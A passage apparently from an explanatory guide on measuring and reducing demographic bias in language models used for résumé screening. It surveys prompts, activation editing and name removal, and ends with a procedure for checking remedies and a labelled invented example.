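Asking the models to be fair slightly reduced the bias in one and slightly increased it in the other two. The placeholder method worked best overall, but it lowered Falcon's accuracy on sentences with only one correct reading from 92.82% to 77.05%. Telling Llama 3 70B that, for example, all flutists are men reversed its bias and made it almost three times as large.

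Results from other tasks are also discouraging. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither of two prompts meant to reduce bias in hiring decisions did so consistently. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to review their answers and correct any bias. The models' average scores on eight benchmarks fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points, mostly because they did worse on the fairness benchmarks. The researchers also trained a model to correct itself, and self-correction raised its average score by up to half a point.

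A fairness instruction is therefore worth trying, but an organisation has to test it in the full prompt it will use, because instructions that worked in a short prompt failed when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer.

Their alternative was to edit the model's activations. They averaged the activations for inputs about Black people and for inputs about White people, and took the difference as a direction u. As the model runs, the edit moves each activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

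v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

They did the same for gender. Gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, including those where the only sign of race was the applicant's college. This is stronger evidence than a good result on the text used to design the remedy. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed assistant can't use it.

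### Removing names from the input

If a program removes every name from a résumé, the model can't respond to names. But in the salary study by Keita and colleagues, adjectives and phrases also contributed to the gap between men and women.

Details other than names can also reveal a person's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models identified ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130 when the researchers removed all these details, ending with languages. The models inferred gender most easily from hobbies and activities.

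Removing languages from résumés isn't enough either. Chen and Xiao (*Beyond the Name*, 2026) gave 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney the same language entry and varied only the text about community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest cues.

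Word choice can also reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes German résumés written by language models. A classifier could often predict the applicant's gender even after a program had removed names and gendered language, because the models used different neutral words for men and women. Applicants who use an assistant can reduce this risk by leaving their name out of the prompt.

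A model that can identify a group may still treat it fairly. Tan and colleagues found that the models favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and White men. But one of their measures was how often a group reached the top score for a job, so a résumé one point short counted the same as one twenty points short. Chen and Xiao found average differences of less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, minority applicants appeared to succeed only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, but this gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Their applicants were all well qualified and most models shortlisted everyone, so the study could have missed a bias that affects borderline candidates.

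Removing names from the input is easy and eliminates one cause of unequal treatment. It also makes the two copies in a name-swap test identical, so the model always passes and the test can no longer detect any remaining bias.

### How a remedy can hide a bias

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this problem with static word embeddings. A popular debiasing method measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and set that position to zero for every word that should be neutral. The bias was gone by this measure, but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the method had left most distances between words unchanged.

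The researchers had a program sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. The researchers also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy.

Some of this accuracy reflects the words' meanings, since the list included "bra" and "breastfeeding" as well as stereotyped words. Still, the experiment shows that a remedy can bring a bias score to zero while leaving information from which a later classifier could learn the same bias, though it doesn't show that a system using these embeddings would make biased decisions.

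### A procedure for checking a remedy

Before anyone develops a remedy, the tester should decide how large a gap is acceptable and set aside names and documents for the final check. They then run the same five checks with and without the remedy:

1. Use new names that played no part in developing the remedy. Match them to the original names on frequency and token count.
2. Put the names into new carrier text, including real documents and the full prompt that the organisation will use. Include borderline applicants.
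3. Try a second task that could show the same bias. If the remedy targeted interview decisions, ask for salary estimates or summaries as well.
4. Measure accuracy on unchanged inputs, and check the share of favourable decisions. A model that rejects everyone has no gap between groups.
5. Look for reversed bias by reporting which group gains. An absolute gap can't distinguish a remedy that halves a bias from one that turns it into an equally small bias in the other direction.

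The tester should compare the two gaps directly. A gap that is significant before the remedy and not significant afterwards may hardly have changed.

### An invented example of a failed remedy

Suppose a company's model favours job applicants with White-sounding names. The company makes copies of past applications using the 40 names from its test, gives every copy of an application the same decision, and fine-tunes the model on them. The tester then runs 1,000 pairs with the original names and 1,000 with 40 new ones. The numbers are invented.

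| Names | Remedy | Only the White name gets a yes | Only the Black name gets a yes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before | 62 | 22 | 4.0 |
| Original | After | 21 | 19 | 0.2 |
| New | Before | 60 | 22 | 3.8 |
| New | After | 55 | 21 | 3.4 |

The remedy passes the original test. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −1.0 to 1.4 points, which includes zero. With new names, the interval runs from 1.7 to 5.1 points, and the gap's fall from 3.8 to 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. The model has learned to treat 40 particular names alike, which does almost nothing for applicants with other names. Accuracy on unchanged applications falls only from 86% to 85%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

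The company could try again with several thousand names, so that the model can't learn each one separately. The tester would then need a third set of names for the final check, because the second set influenced the choice of remedy. If the company removes names instead, the tester has to use other cues, such as an alumni group or a dialect, because any name test would show a gap of exactly zero.
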